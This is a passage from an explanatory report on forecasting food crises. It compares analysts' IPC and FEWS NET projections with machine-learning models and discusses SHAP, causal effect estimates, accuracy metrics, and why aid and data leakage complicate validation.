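The World Food Programme (WFP) instead predicted the results of its own surveys, for which it interviews households by phone every day in about 20 countries. *On the forecastability of food insecurity* (Foini, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2023) used these interviews, along with data on conflict, weather and the economy, to forecast the share of people with insufficient food consumption. *Forecasting trends in food security with real time data* (Herteux, Räth and colleagues, 2023) extended such forecasts to 60 days for regions of Mali, Nigeria, Syria and Yemen. The best results came from reservoir computing, a type of neural network that can learn from relatively little data because only its last layer is trained. Another WFP model estimates current consumption in places without recent surveys.

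A survey result has two advantages as a target. No working group has to agree on it, and it arrives daily instead of every few months. But a forecast of food consumption is a poor substitute for a forecast of an IPC phase. In the 32,433 cases where the harmonized dataset has both, the correlation between the phone-survey Food Consumption Score and the IPC phase is only 0.02. The score's correlation with FEWS NET's phases is 0.32. Differences between countries may hide a closer relationship within each one, and phone surveys miss people without phones. Even so, WFP's forecast could be right about consumption and still be of very little use to an agency trying to anticipate the next IPC map.

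The World Bank's current system issues separate alerts for different causes of hunger. *Joint Food Security Monitor* (Lomme and Andrée, 2025) describes its monthly data, which cover 17 countries and were most recently updated for Yemen in May 2026. The system builds on a method that Penson, Lomme and colleagues developed for Yemen in *A Data-Driven Approach for Early Detection of Food Insecurity*. For each indicator, such as fuel prices or deaths from conflict, the modellers find the level that best predicted past deteriorations. They then combine the alerts with other data in a regression to estimate how many people are at risk.

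The two alert levels, "Heightened" and "Critical", weigh missed deteriorations and false alarms differently. Heightened puts two thirds of the weight on misses, and Critical puts two thirds on false alarms. Suppose a low cut-off for fuel prices would miss 10% of deteriorations and give false alarms in 40% of other months, while a high one would miss 40% and give false alarms in 10%. For a Heightened alert, the low cut-off would score 20 (two thirds of 10 plus one third of 40) and the high one 30. A lower score is better, so the modellers would choose the low cut-off. For a Critical alert, the scores would be reversed and they would choose the high one.

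All of these systems learn at least some of their settings from past data. In *CERES*, Pedersen (2026) instead chose the initial weights for a forecasting formula by hand.

### How SHAP divides up a forecast

A forecast made by 300 trees is hard to explain by reading the trees, so researchers use SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which divides the difference between one forecast and the average forecast among the inputs. The method uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together.

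Suppose the average forecast is 40%, and a district with high prices and low rain gets 80%. With only the prices taken into account, the forecast would be 60%, and with only the rain it would be 50%. How much each input adds depends on which comes first:

| Order | Added by prices | Added by rain |
|---|---|---|
| Prices first | 20 points | 20 points |
| Rain first | 30 points | 10 points |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 25 points | 15 points |

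The two SHAP values add up to 40 points, the whole difference from the average forecast. With many inputs, there are too many orders to try one by one, but the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to compute the exact values quickly.

Researchers average SHAP values over many forecasts, ignoring their signs, to see which inputs matter most overall. Machefer and colleagues did this for about 75,000 forecasts from January 2023 to May 2024 in which the IPC model, the FEWS NET model or both predicted a crisis. Economic, weather and crop inputs together accounted for about 57% of the total. Conflict and disaster risk accounted for about 13% each. The contribution of prices rose sharply once prices were more than 1.5 standard deviations above the seasonal norm.

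Economic inputs contributed most to the predictions in 68% of districts in West Africa, while weather and crops contributed most in 73% of districts in southern Asia. In the Palestinian territories, the contribution of conflict rose by 79% in October 2023. Knowing how much each input contributed can help an analyst check whether a forecast has a sensible basis. If a model predicted a crisis in Gaza mainly from low rainfall, the analyst would have good reason to distrust it.

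### Why SHAP does not identify causes

SHAP describes how a model arrives at its output. An input can be very useful for prediction without causing the outcome. In household surveys, for example, families skipping meals in January may be a good sign of a crisis in April, but they skip meals because of the food shortage.

High food prices may work in a similar way. Food is always expensive in some districts, perhaps because they are poor, remote and badly governed. The price level helps the model separate these districts from better-off ones, but a fall in prices would not necessarily take them out of Phase 3.

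SHAP can also make a real cause look unimportant. Busker and colleagues included conflict in their model, but it was not among the most important inputs. When war broke out in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, in November 2020, the conflict data clearly showed the violence three months before FEWS NET's phases showed a food crisis. The model failed to predict that crisis. Its training data contained no conflict of that size, and food insecurity had fallen after some large attacks, such as the Mogadishu bombing of October 2017. Conflict had a low SHAP value because the model had not learned what a major war does to food supplies.

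### Estimating the effects of shocks

In a separate analysis, Machefer and colleagues looked for causes by comparing unusually bad months with other months in the same district. A month counted as a shock if, for example, rainfall was at least one standard deviation below the district's average, or violence was at least one standard deviation above it. They estimated how much the shock changed the probability of Phase 3+ three months later.

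Bad months may differ from others in more than one way, so the researchers adjusted for things that could cause both the shock and the crisis. They adjusted for weather when studying conflict, and for weather, conflict and economic growth when studying prices. Their method combines a model of when shocks happen with a model of when crises happen. It works if the researchers have measured all the important common causes and at least one of the two models is right.

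In the table, an average input has an importance of roughly 1. The effects are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. ACLED and UCDP are databases of conflict events.

| Input | Importance for prediction (SHAP) | Effect on IPC crisis | Effect on FEWS NET crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food price level | 2.71 | +0.4 (−0.5 to 1.4) | Could not estimate |
| INFORM Risk Index | 2.05 | Could not estimate | Could not estimate |
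| Low annual rainfall | 1.63 | +1.9 (0.6 to 3.2) | +0.6 (−0.3 to 1.3) |
| Unusual temperature | 0.73 | +1.4 (0.3 to 2.5) | +2.0 (1.4 to 2.5) |
| Food price spike | 0.59 | +1.0 (0.1 to 1.8) | +0.3 (−0.4 to 0.9) |
| Low soil moisture | 0.41 | +2.2 (0.9 to 3.4) | +2.4 (1.6 to 3.2) |
| Conflict events (ACLED) | 0.35 | +1.7 (0.8 to 2.6) | +2.1 (1.2 to 3.1) |
| Drought events | 0.24 | +2.4 (−0.1 to 4.8) | +4.6 (3.2 to 6.0) |
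| Conflict events (UCDP) | 0.16 | +4.9 (3.1 to 6.8) | +3.4 (2.3 to 4.7) |

The food price level is the strongest predictor of a crisis but has no detectable effect on the risk of one. A surge in conflict events measurably raises that risk, even though conflict events are among the weakest predictors. By the largest estimate, for every 100 districts with a surge in violence, about five more would be in Phase 3+ three months later than if violence had stayed at its usual level. Estimates based on ACLED data are smaller than those based on UCDP data, possibly because ACLED also counts protests and violence without deaths.

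The researchers had expected some divergence, because the two analyses depend on different kinds of variation. An input that hardly changes, such as a country's risk index, can be excellent for telling Yemen from Senegal. But its effect can't be estimated by comparing months within Yemen, because it is nearly the same in all of them. Conflict events also overlap with other inputs. If the number of displaced people already shows that a country is at war, a count of last month's battles adds little to the forecast.

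### How far to trust the effects

The result for price levels is weak evidence that high prices don't matter. In 89% of the records, the other data made a high-price month either almost certain or almost impossible, which left few fair comparisons. The figure was 97% with FEWS NET's labels, and the researchers made no estimate for them. The interval for IPC labels extends to +1.4 points, so the effect of high prices could be larger than the +1.0 points estimated for a price spike.

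The findings on rainfall and price spikes depend on which classification system supplies the labels. Machefer and colleagues identify weather and crops as the only group in which a leading predictor is also a cause, but annual rainfall has a clear effect only on the IPC's phases. The estimates for conflict, soil moisture and temperature are more convincing because they hold for both systems. However, the weather effects appear only when the researchers compare severe shocks with all other months. They found no significant effect for each step of gradually worsening weather.

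An unmeasured common cause could also account for much of what they found. A blockade, for instance, might come with heavy fighting and also stop food deliveries, and the analysis would then attribute some of the blockade's harm to the fighting. The researchers measured this weakness with E-values, which show how strong a hidden cause would have to be to account for an entire estimate. For UCDP events and IPC phases the value is 1.42. A blockade that made both surges in violence and food crises about 1.4 times as likely could therefore be enough to produce the whole estimate, and effects of that size would not be unusual in a war zone.

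The effects are also measured on published phases. Analysts read reports of fighting before they grade a district, and some may choose Phase 3 over Phase 2 partly because of those reports. The estimated effect of conflict would then include its influence on the analysts as well as on people's food.

These distinctions matter when agencies use a forecast to choose a response. Balashankar, Zimmer and colleagues, who developed the news model and plan weekly forecasts for 78 countries, suggest in *Reading between the lines* that low rainfall behind an alert would call for more irrigation, while disrupted grain imports would call for a new import strategy or food aid. A sudden rise in reports of failed imports is at least closer to a shock than a permanently high price is. But the model's reliance on those reports does not show that failed imports caused the shortage. Even a reliable estimate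 of the harm from failed imports would not show how much a new import strategy would help.

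## How accurate the forecasts have been

Researchers score analysts' projections the same way they score model forecasts, by comparing them with the phase that analysts later assign to the same area. The published scores range from about 20% to nearly 100%, largely because they measure different things.

### The measures

Suppose a model gives ten districts the following probabilities of being in Phase 3+ in three months, and five of the districts turn out to be in Phase 3+.

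| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| In Phase 3+ three months later? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |

If an aid agency treats 50% or more as a warning, it gets four warnings, for districts A to D.

- **Accuracy** is the share of all forecasts that were right. The model was right about A, B, D, F, H, I and J, so its accuracy is 70%.
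- **Precision** is the share of warnings that were right. Three of the four were, which is 75%.
- **Recall** is the share of crises that had a warning. Three of the five did, which is 60%.
- **F1** combines precision and recall, and is low if either of them is low. Here it is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.
- **The Brier score** is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting a crisis as 1 and no crisis as 0. District A adds only (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, while G adds (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The average for the ten districts is 0.18, and lower is better.
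- **PR-AUC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, does not depend on a cut-off. A common way to calculate it is to go down the list from the highest probability and note the precision at each crisis: 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/7. The average is 0.85. A random order would score about 0.5, because half of these districts are in crisis.

Accuracy is easy to misread because most districts stay in the same phase from one assessment to the next. Suppose 900 of 1,000 district-seasons keep their phase, and 40 of the other 100 are onsets, in which a district moves from below Phase 3 to Phase 3 or worse. A persistence baseline, which always forecasts no change, would be 90% accurate but miss all 40 onsets.

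Suppose a model also forecasts no change, except for 60 onset warnings. Twenty are right, and 40 are false alarms in districts that kept their phase. The model catches half of the onsets, but its accuracy is only 88%. Most agencies would still prefer it to the baseline.

### Analysts' projections

*Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) checked FEWS NET's projections for 25 African countries from 2009 to 2020. The projections were 84% accurate overall, but accuracy fell sharply as food insecurity got worse, and incorrect projections tended to overstate its severity.

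*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections* (Bertetti, Agnolucci and colleagues, 2024) provides baselines for judging that figure. It compares each of FEWS NET's near-term projections for 24 African countries and Yemen since 2016 with the assessment in the next report, then tests three simple rules the same way.

| Forecast | Average accuracy |
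|---|---|
| FEWS NET's projection | 78% |
| Same phase as in the last report (persistence) | 76% |
| The worse of the last two phases | 74% |
| Same phase as in this season last year | 67% |

FEWS NET's analysts were two percentage points more accurate than a persistence forecast, which assumes that conditions will stay the same. This is a small gain for so much work, but correctly predicting the onset of a crisis, the analysts' main aim, has little effect on overall accuracy. As in the example above, they could predict many onsets correctly and lose most of the gain in accuracy to false alarms.

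Accuracy also varied widely between countries. It was around 92% in Uganda and Cameroon, where conditions are fairly stable or the causes of hunger change slowly. It was 60% in South Sudan, which Bertetti and colleagues attribute to sudden violence, and 57% in Somalia. One of the worst results in Somalia came in late 2019, when analysts had expected poor rain and the country had floods instead. Accuracy across all countries fell most in mid-2020, when FEWS NET overestimated how much the COVID-19 pandemic would worsen hunger in the short term. Even so, 98.7% of projections were within one phase of the later assessment.

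Two earlier studies also found that unusual weather makes projections less accurate. *How accurate is food security early warning?* (Choularton and Krishnamurthy, 2019) found high overall accuracy in Ethiopia between 2011 and 2017, but accuracy fell significantly during the El Niño of 2015–16, and results were mixed when areas moved into crisis. *Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions* (Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva, 2020) extended the work to the Greater Horn of Africa and found that uncertainty about the weather affected FEWS NET's overall accuracy twice as much as conflict did. With El Niño back in late 2026, current projections for the region may be less reliable than usual.

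They also found that analysts were better at projecting moves into crisis in areas where such moves were frequent, possibly because the causes are better understood there.

### FEWS NET and the IPC in Somalia

These studies all tested FEWS NET. HeiGIT compared its projections with the IPC's, using Somali data from 2017 to 2025.

| | FEWS NET | IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Projection matched the later assessment | 61.8% | 64.5% |
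| Projection was too severe | 26.6% | 22.0% |
| Projection was too mild | 11.6% | 13.6% |
| Pairs of projection and assessment periods | 24 | 12 |

Both systems therefore overestimated severity about twice as often as they underestimated it. They were most reliable when they projected Phase 1 or 2. Fewer than half of their projections of Phase 3 or 4 matched the later assessment, and projections of Phase 4 were followed by a lower phase more often than by Phase 4. The largest errors came near the end of major droughts or just after them, when analysts expected the effects to last longer than they did.

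HeiGIT regards this as a reasonable precaution, since missing a crisis can lead to deaths. A false alarm can also do harm if the money spent on it comes out of the budget for a real crisis. Some apparent false alarms may have been crises that aid prevented, though the researchers doubt this happened often enough in Somalia to matter much.

The two systems agreed closely on current conditions, with an average phase of 2.26 for FEWS NET and 2.28 for the IPC. Their projections differed more. In some southern and central districts, FEWS NET projected Phase 4 or worse for 20–30% of months and the IPC for 10% or less. An agency that acts on Phase 4 projections would have acted much more often there using FEWS NET.

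HeiGIT tested the two systems differently, so the IPC's 2.7-point lead in accuracy does not show that its analysts are better. For a projection covering February to May, HeiGIT compared FEWS NET's version with an assessment for February and the IPC's with one for June, after the period had ended. But FEWS NET had usually made its projections four to eight months ahead, while the IPC had made most of its projections two to five months ahead. The IPC data also have a gap from June 2021 to July 2022, during a long drought.

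### Why the analysts' scores are not comparable

| Study | Places and years | Projections tested | What counts as one case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backer and Billing | 25 African countries, 2009–2020 | FEWS NET, medium-term | A square on a grid | 84% |
| Bertetti and colleagues | 24 African countries and Yemen, from 2016 | FEWS NET, near-term | A livelihood zone within a district | 78% |
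| HeiGIT | Somalia, 2017–2025 | FEWS NET, medium-term | A district | 61.8% |
| HeiGIT | Somalia, 2017–2025 | IPC, first projection | A district | 64.5% |

Somalia is one of the hardest countries to forecast, and accuracy will always look higher for a set of countries that includes Uganda, so the last column alone doesn't show that projections have become much worse.

Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a case. A hypothetical country might have one herding zone that covers 80 grid squares and 20 farming zones that cover one square each. If analysts are right about the herding zone and half of the farming zones, their accuracy is 90% by square (90 of 100) but 52% by zone (11 of 21). Neither figure accounts for how many people live in each zone.

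Comparing scores from different studies can be misleading, as the results for Somalia show. FEWS NET's near-term projections there scored 57% in one study, and its medium-term projections scored 61.8% in another. Analysts are very unlikely to forecast better when they look further ahead, so the difference almost certainly comes from the years, areas and pairing rules the studies used.

All these studies also compare analysts' forecasts with later assessments by the same organisation, so they would not detect a consistent bias in its grades. HeiGIT therefore describes its test as a measure of internal consistency, not an independent validation.

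### Models against persistence

Machefer and colleagues tested their models on successive four-month periods, each time training only on earlier records. The table gives average results for forecasts of Phase 3+ made three months ahead. "Changing districts" are those that were in Phase 3+ at some times but not others.

| | IPC: accuracy, all districts | IPC: F1, changing districts | FEWS NET: accuracy, all districts | FEWS NET: F1, changing districts |
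|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (neural network) | 87% | 0.79 | 90% | 0.72 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 85% | 0.77 | 87% | 0.72 |
| Persistence | 84% | 0.74 | 90% | 0.74 |

Both models did slightly better than persistence with IPC labels, but neither did with FEWS NET labels, even though the models had 83 possible inputs and persistence had one. The 0.02 difference in F1 with FEWS NET labels is too small to show that persistence was better, because scores varied by more than that from one test period to the next.

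The models look stronger on the Brier score. In changing districts with FEWS NET labels, TabPFN scored 0.14, the trees 0.17 and persistence 0.20. Part of this advantage is artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, because persistence always forecasts 0% or 100% and the Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily. Persistence was right in 80% of these cases. If it had forecast 20% and 80% instead, it would have scored 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, slightly better than the trees but still worse than TabPFN. With IPC labels, the same adjustment improves persistence from 0.26 to 0.19, behind the trees at 0.18 and TabPFN at 0.16. So TabPFN seems to have learned something beyond the last phase, but the gain is modest.

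A model can also work without a recent assessment, unlike a persistence forecast, which repeats the last published phase. When Machefer and colleagues removed that phase from their model's inputs, the scores on their larger dataset fell by no more than seven percentage points.

Performance also hardly changed between forecasts for three, six and nine months ahead. This is probably because the models mostly pick out places that are often in crisis, which are about as easy to identify nine months ahead as three. A model that relied mainly on signs of a coming shock should get worse as the lead time grows.

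The study does not report how many onsets the models correctly predicted. Even in changing districts, most cases are months with no change. Escalation, which includes onsets, was one of the targets the researchers set aside.

### Why PR-AUC depends on how common crises are

Machefer and colleagues rely mainly on PR-AUC, where their models beat a "no-skill" baseline by 15 to 50 percentage points with IPC labels. This baseline ranks districts at random, so its PR-AUC is roughly the share of cases in crisis. It is much easier to beat than persistence, which has no PR-AUC because it does not rank districts by probability.

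A random ranking scores higher when crises are common, so the same PR-AUC can be excellent in one country and poor in another. The table shows some results for the gradient-boosted trees, with the last two columns calculated from the published scores. The "possible gain" is the difference between a random ranking's score and a perfect score of 1.

| Country and labels | Cases in Phase 3+ | PR-AUC | Gain over random ranking | Share of possible gain |
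|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen, FEWS NET | 96.4% | 0.995 | 0.031 | 86% |
| Afghanistan, IPC | 90.7% | 0.963 | 0.056 | 60% |
| Somalia, FEWS NET | 35.5% | 0.604 | 0.249 | 39% |
| Afghanistan, FEWS NET | 29.3% | 0.404 | 0.111 | 16% |
| Kenya, FEWS NET | 9.1% | 0.807 | 0.716 | 79% |

Afghanistan's two models have very different PR-AUC scores, but which one improved more on a random ranking depends on how the gain is measured. The model with the lower score gained about twice as much in absolute terms (0.111 against 0.056). The other model had little room to improve, because a random ranking already scored 0.907, but it achieved 60% of its possible gain, against 16% for the lower-scoring model. Both comparisons are legitimate, so PR-AUC alone does not show which model is more useful.

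Machefer and colleagues attribute the gap between the two Afghan scores to the different shares of crises rather than to a failure of the model. This seems too generous given the Brier scores. With FEWS NET labels, the model scored 0.290 in Afghanistan. A constant forecast of a 29.3% chance of crisis for every district in every month would have scored 0.207, which is better. Nobody could have known that percentage in advance, but a useful model ought to beat a forecast that never changes. Kenya's result also shows that a model can score well where crises are rare.

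Pooling countries also inflates the overall scores. With FEWS NET labels, the trees had a PR-AUC of 0.876 for all 22 countries combined, but when each country was scored separately, they did better than that only in Yemen, South Sudan and Haiti. A model can do well on the combined list by ranking Yemeni districts above Malawian ones, which is easier than ranking districts within Malawi, where the trees scored 0.189.

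### How many onsets the models caught

Busker and colleagues counted onsets directly in their study of Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia. They trained their models on data up to 2019 and tested them on 2019–2022, which had 153 onsets. The table covers forecasts up to three months ahead.

| Main livelihood | Onsets | Share the model caught | Compared with FEWS NET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | 96 | 20% | Similar |
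| Herding and crops | 22 | 20–50% | Similar |
| Crop farming | 35 | None | FEWS NET caught roughly 25–65% |

The same models explained more than 60% of the variation in phases up to three months ahead, and they beat persistence for all three livelihoods. They could do this while missing most onsets because much of the variation is between places that are usually badly off and places that usually are not. The researchers also counted a warning as wrong if the crisis began one assessment later than forecast.

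The models gave fewer false alarms than FEWS NET. In the two herding groups, they gave false alarms in about 5% of the cases without an onset. Because such cases are much more common than onsets, even this low rate could produce more false alarms than correct warnings. If the 96 onsets in herding areas were among 800 cases, a 5% rate would produce about 35 false alarms, compared with 19 correct warnings.

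In crop-farming areas, FEWS NET's forecasts were clearly better than those from the models built by Busker and colleagues. They suggest this is because their models lacked good data on crop yields, while FEWS NET's analysts had crop monitoring, seasonal weather forecasts and soil moisture predictions.

*Predicting food crises using news streams* reports much better results. It looked for "outbreaks", in which a district enters Phase 3+ and stays there for at least two periods. There were 1,852 of these in 21 countries between 2009 and 2020. The researchers set each model's cut-offs so that 80% of its warnings were right, then counted the outbreaks it predicted.

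| Forecast | Precision | Outbreaks caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEWS NET's analysts | 71% | About 945 | 51% |
| Model with rainfall, prices, conflict and similar data | 80% | 1,145 | 62% |
| Model with news | 80% | 1,432 | 77% |
| Model with both | 80% | 1,677 | 91% |

The model with both kinds of data also predicted 43 of the 48 outbreaks that reached Phase 4 or 5. Forecasts were more accurate where there was more news coverage, but the model did not depend on a few publishers. When the researchers removed the ten largest sources, which supplied 38% of the articles, its error rose by 39% but remained below that of the model without news.

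The forecasts would probably be less accurate in practice, partly because the researchers saw the results before choosing the cut-offs that gave 80% precision. A forecaster has to choose the cut-offs in advance.

Second, the timing may make the results look better than they were. The 2021 draft by Balashankar and colleagues predicted an outbreak only when forecasts were high for two quarters in a row. A three-month forecast for the second quarter uses data up to the end of the first, when the crisis has already begun. If the published study kept this rule, some of its predictions would have come too late to be warnings. The same would apply to the analysts' results, so this would affect the recall figures more than the ranking.

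Third, the results depend on the sample and method. In the draft, which covered 15 countries and used a simpler statistical model, FEWS NET's analysts caught 66% of outbreaks and the model without news caught 54%, although the analysts had lower precision. In the published study, the model without news caught more outbreaks than the analysts. The model with both kinds of data came first in both versions, so that result is more secure.

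Andree and colleagues found that predictions from the World Bank's crisis model also compared favourably with expert outlooks, particularly further ahead. The World Bank explains that the model lets users specify how much worse a missed outbreak is than a false alarm, then adjusts its predictions to minimise the total harm from both errors rather than to maximise accuracy. If a miss is five times as bad, for example, a warning is worthwhile whenever the probability of an outbreak is above one in six.

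There is less evidence for CERES, which issues weekly forecasts for 43 countries. Pedersen reports that CERES gave its highest alert for all four past emergencies used to check it, but calls this a sanity check and makes no claim about future performance. A system that always gave every country its highest alert would have had the same result. Pedersen has promised to check every new forecast publicly, which would be a much better test.

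### Whether models catch onsets that analysts miss

Two forecasters who each predict half of all onsets may be predicting different ones. The best evidence of how much their predictions overlap would be a list of onsets showing who predicted each, but none of these studies includes one.

In the news study, the model with both kinds of data correctly predicted 1,677 outbreaks and the analysts 945, so the model predicted at least 732 that the analysts missed. Adding the analysts' projections to the model made no significant difference to its error, so the projections seem to have contained little useful information that the model lacked. This is good evidence that a model can predict outbreaks that analysts miss, at least on past data and with cut-offs chosen afterwards.

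In the crop-farming areas of the Horn of Africa, however, FEWS NET caught between 9 and 23 of the 35 onsets, and the model caught none. An agency that had replaced the analysts with that model would have lost all of those warnings. In herding areas, the two caught similar numbers. Using both there might have caught more than either alone, but only if they caught different onsets.

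## What can be validated when a warning changes the outcome

All the accuracy scores for projections and models compare a forecast with the phase that analysts later assigned. A similar test works well for weather, because a forecast of rain does not change the rain. But a forecast of hunger may bring food aid. If enough arrives, the crisis does not happen and the forecast counts as an error.

### When a correct warning looks false

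Take a district that will be in Phase 4 (Emergency) in six months unless it gets more aid than agencies have planned.

| | Enough extra aid arrives | Too little extra aid arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster warned | No emergency, so the warning looks like a false alarm | Emergency, so the warning looks correct |
| The forecaster did not warn | No emergency, so the forecaster looks right | Emergency, so the forecaster missed it |

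When enough aid arrives, the scores are backwards. A forecaster who saw the danger loses marks, and one who overlooked it gains them.

Suppose a forecaster issues 100 warnings, of which 70 would come true without extra aid. If aid prevents 25 of these crises, only 45 warnings will look correct, for a precision of 45%. If donors had ignored the warnings, the precision would have been 70%. A reassuring forecast may also lead an agency to send its food elsewhere, which helps to cause a crisis that nobody predicted.

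A severe projection may be followed by a milder phase because the warning brought aid, because analysts overstated the danger, preferring to be wrong in that direction, or because the weather was hard to predict. *5 Key Reasons FEWS NET Should Be a National and International Priority* (2026) says the "clear" reason FEWS NET tends to overstate the worst crises is that alarming forecasts bring aid. The underlying study, by Backer and Billing, reached a more cautious conclusion, that differences in humanitarian response, climate and conflict all appeared to be connected to the errors. Choularton and Krishnamurthy think the poor results in Ethiopia during the El Niño of 2015–16 were probably due to its uneven effects and to greater uncertainty in the forecasts.

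HeiGIT doubts that averted crises explain much of its results for Somalia, because agencies had taken little anticipatory action there. But ordinary emergency aid can also lower an area's phase, and the errors were largest at the end of the droughts, after relief operations had had time to grow. The phases alone are not enough to tell whether the aid or the analysts' pessimism caused the errors.

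IPC and FEWS NET projections already include the aid that agencies are likely to deliver, so aid can explain only some of the cases where conditions turn out better than projected. In one outlook from June 2026, FEWS NET expected food aid to cover 50–75% of the needs of at least a quarter of the population. If that much arrives and conditions are still better than projected, the projection was too severe for some other reason. Aid can make a correct projection look like a false alarm only if more arrives than expected. If less arrives, the projection will tend to look too mild, which is a real risk while donors are cutting budgets.

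The machine-learning model by Machefer and colleagues has no input for food aid, but it learns from phases that aid has already lowered. If droughts in a district have usually brought enough rations to keep it in Phase 2, the model will learn to associate drought there with Phase 2. After a cut in funding, the same drought could put the district in Phase 4, and little in the model's inputs would indicate the difference.

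### How maps mark the effect of aid

IPC maps use a bag symbol to mark areas that receive, or will receive, a significant amount of food aid. FEWS NET does the same, and also publishes a second set of maps with an exclamation mark on areas that would probably be at least one phase worse without food aid. In northern Mozambique in April 2022, for example, its analysts used "Phase 2!" for areas where regular aid covered at least a quarter of food needs for at least one in five households.

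The bag symbol shows only that there is aid, while the exclamation mark represents an estimate of what would happen without that aid. FEWS NET puts the exclamation mark on both projections and assessments, so an evaluator can use it to sort apparent errors.

| Projection | Later assessment | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 3 | Phase 2 | The projection was too severe |
| Phase 3 | Phase 2! | Unexpected aid averted a crisis |
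| Phase 2! | Phase 3 | Less aid arrived than expected, or it was not enough |

Suppose analysts project Phase 3+ for 100 areas. Later, 50 of the areas are in Phase 3+, 20 are in Phase 2! and 30 are in plain Phase 2. The evaluator can report that 50% of the projections came true and that up to 70% may have been right about the danger.

This helps, but the mark is another judgement by FEWS NET's analysts. An analyst who projected Phase 3 has some reason to prefer Phase 2! to plain Phase 2, because it makes the projection look better. The mark also covers only food aid, though health care and clean water can prevent deaths too. And it is evidence that aid held off a crisis, not that a warning brought the aid. A camp that has received rations for ten years may have the mark in every report, whether or not anyone issued a warning.

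FEWS NET makes a similar adjustment to its population figures. According to its *Food Assistance Outlook Brief* (2026), its estimate of people in need includes those in lower phases who would probably be in Phase 3 or worse without food aid. In a district with 15,000 people in Phase 3+ and 12,000 whom rations keep in Phase 2, the IPC would report 15,000 people in Phase 3+, while FEWS NET would report 27,000 people in need. The second figure is a better test of a forecast of what would happen without aid, but it is approximate because FEWS NET's methods for estimating need include rough calculations that multiply population by the likely share in crisis (FEWS NET, 2026).

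### When the forecaster also grades the result

Bertetti and colleagues, like most evaluators, checked FEWS NET's projections against FEWS NET's own later assessments. HeiGIT points out that a projection and the assessment that follows it may share data, assumptions and expert judgement. Suppose analysts project Phase 3 for June because they expect a harvest to fail. In June, the survey results are compatible with either Phase 2 or Phase 3. If the analysts still believe that the harvest failed, they will probably choose Phase 3, and their projection will count as correct even if they were wrong about the harvest both times.

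Many models have the same weakness because they use past grades or projections as inputs and are tested against later grades. A model can then score well by learning the analysts' habits. Removing the most recent grade from the inputs shows how much the model depends on it, but the model is still tested against grades the analysts chose.

One partial remedy is to test the forecast against another institution's classifications, for example by comparing the predictions of a model trained on IPC phases with FEWS NET's classifications. A match would show that the model had learned more than one group's habits, but a mismatch would be harder to interpret because the two systems often disagree about the same district.

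### Too few famines

Famines are so rare that even a perfect scoring method could not measure precisely how well a model predicts them. A model that correctly predicted 12 of 15 famines would have a recall of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 93%. A second model that predicted nine of them would have a recall of 60%, with an interval from about 36% to 80%, so it would be far from certain that the first was better. Measuring a recall of 80% to within five percentage points would require data on around 250 famines.

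These intervals are also calculated as if each famine were independent of the others. In December 2024, the IPC found famine in several camps and communities in Sudan, all affected by the same war. A model might predict all of these famines or miss them all, depending on how it accounted for the danger of that war. Fifteen famines from five wars therefore provide much less evidence of a model's accuracy than 15 unrelated ones.

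Recall also doesn't account for false alarms. If the 15 famines occurred among 10,000 area assessments and the model wrongly predicted famine in 1% of the others, it would produce about 100 false alarms and 12 correct warnings.

HeiGIT's data for Somalia had too few cases of Phase 5 to judge the projections. Researchers can instead test forecasts of Phase 4 or malnutrition rates, for which there are many more results. Good performance on these would be encouraging, but a model might still fail when a siege or a collapse in health care turns an emergency into a famine.

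### Tests on past data

The most basic test is to train a model on earlier years and test it on later ones. Machefer and colleagues did this for 50 countries, training on data from before January 2023 and testing on data from January 2023 to May 2024. Boosted trees had a PR-AUC of 0.80 with IPC labels and 0.72 with FEWS NET labels. Combining many test periods raised the scores to 0.885 and 0.876. The difference shows the danger of relying on one period, but it does not prove that forecasts got worse, because PR-AUC also depends on how common crises are.

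The training and test data have to be split by time. The dataset repeats an IPC phase for every month in which the analysis was valid, so a random split could put March in the training data and April, with the same phase from the same workshop, in the test data. A model could then get April right by repeating March's phase. The training data should also exclude any phases a forecaster would not yet have known, such as those for February and March when forecasting April in January.

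Nested cross-validation tests a model over many periods and keeps the data used to choose its settings separate from the data used for the final score. Machefer and colleagues ran three other four-month tests on earlier records before each test period to choose the inputs and settings, such as the number of trees. Without this separation, researchers could try 100 versions and report the one that did best on the test data, when it may have done so by chance.

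The repeated tests also show how much performance varies. In districts whose phase changes over time, TabPFN had an average PR-AUC of 0.87 ± 0.08 with IPC labels. But nested cross-validation does not guard against overfitting in choices made outside it, and for some of their F1 scores, Machefer and colleagues chose each country's warning cut-off using the test data. They acknowledge that these scores are retrospective.

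Future data can also enter through the inputs, as Machefer and colleagues admit may have happened when they filled gaps in prices. They also normalised values across the whole dataset instead of separately for each training period, which can leak more future data. For example, if a district's price index stayed close to 100 until 2020 and then rose to around 200, a 2019 value of 110 would be unusually high compared with earlier values but low compared with the whole-series average of about 150. The model would receive a low value only because prices rose later.

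The displacement data may contain a more serious leak. The yearly figures include the number of people displaced at the end of the year, and the researchers matched them to the other data by country and year. They used the previous year's INFORM index to avoid including future information, but describe no such lag for displacement. If there was no lag, the record for Sudan in January 2023 already contained the number of people displaced that December, eight months after war broke out. This would matter because the model relied on the number of displaced people more than on any other conflict input.

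Machefer and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers could check whether information unavailable on the forecast date inflated the model's scores. They would need to rebuild each input without that information and rerun the tests. If the scores barely changed, the leaks were harmless. Even then, the tests would show only that the model can predict published phases under past conditions, including past levels of aid.

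### Tests against other evidence

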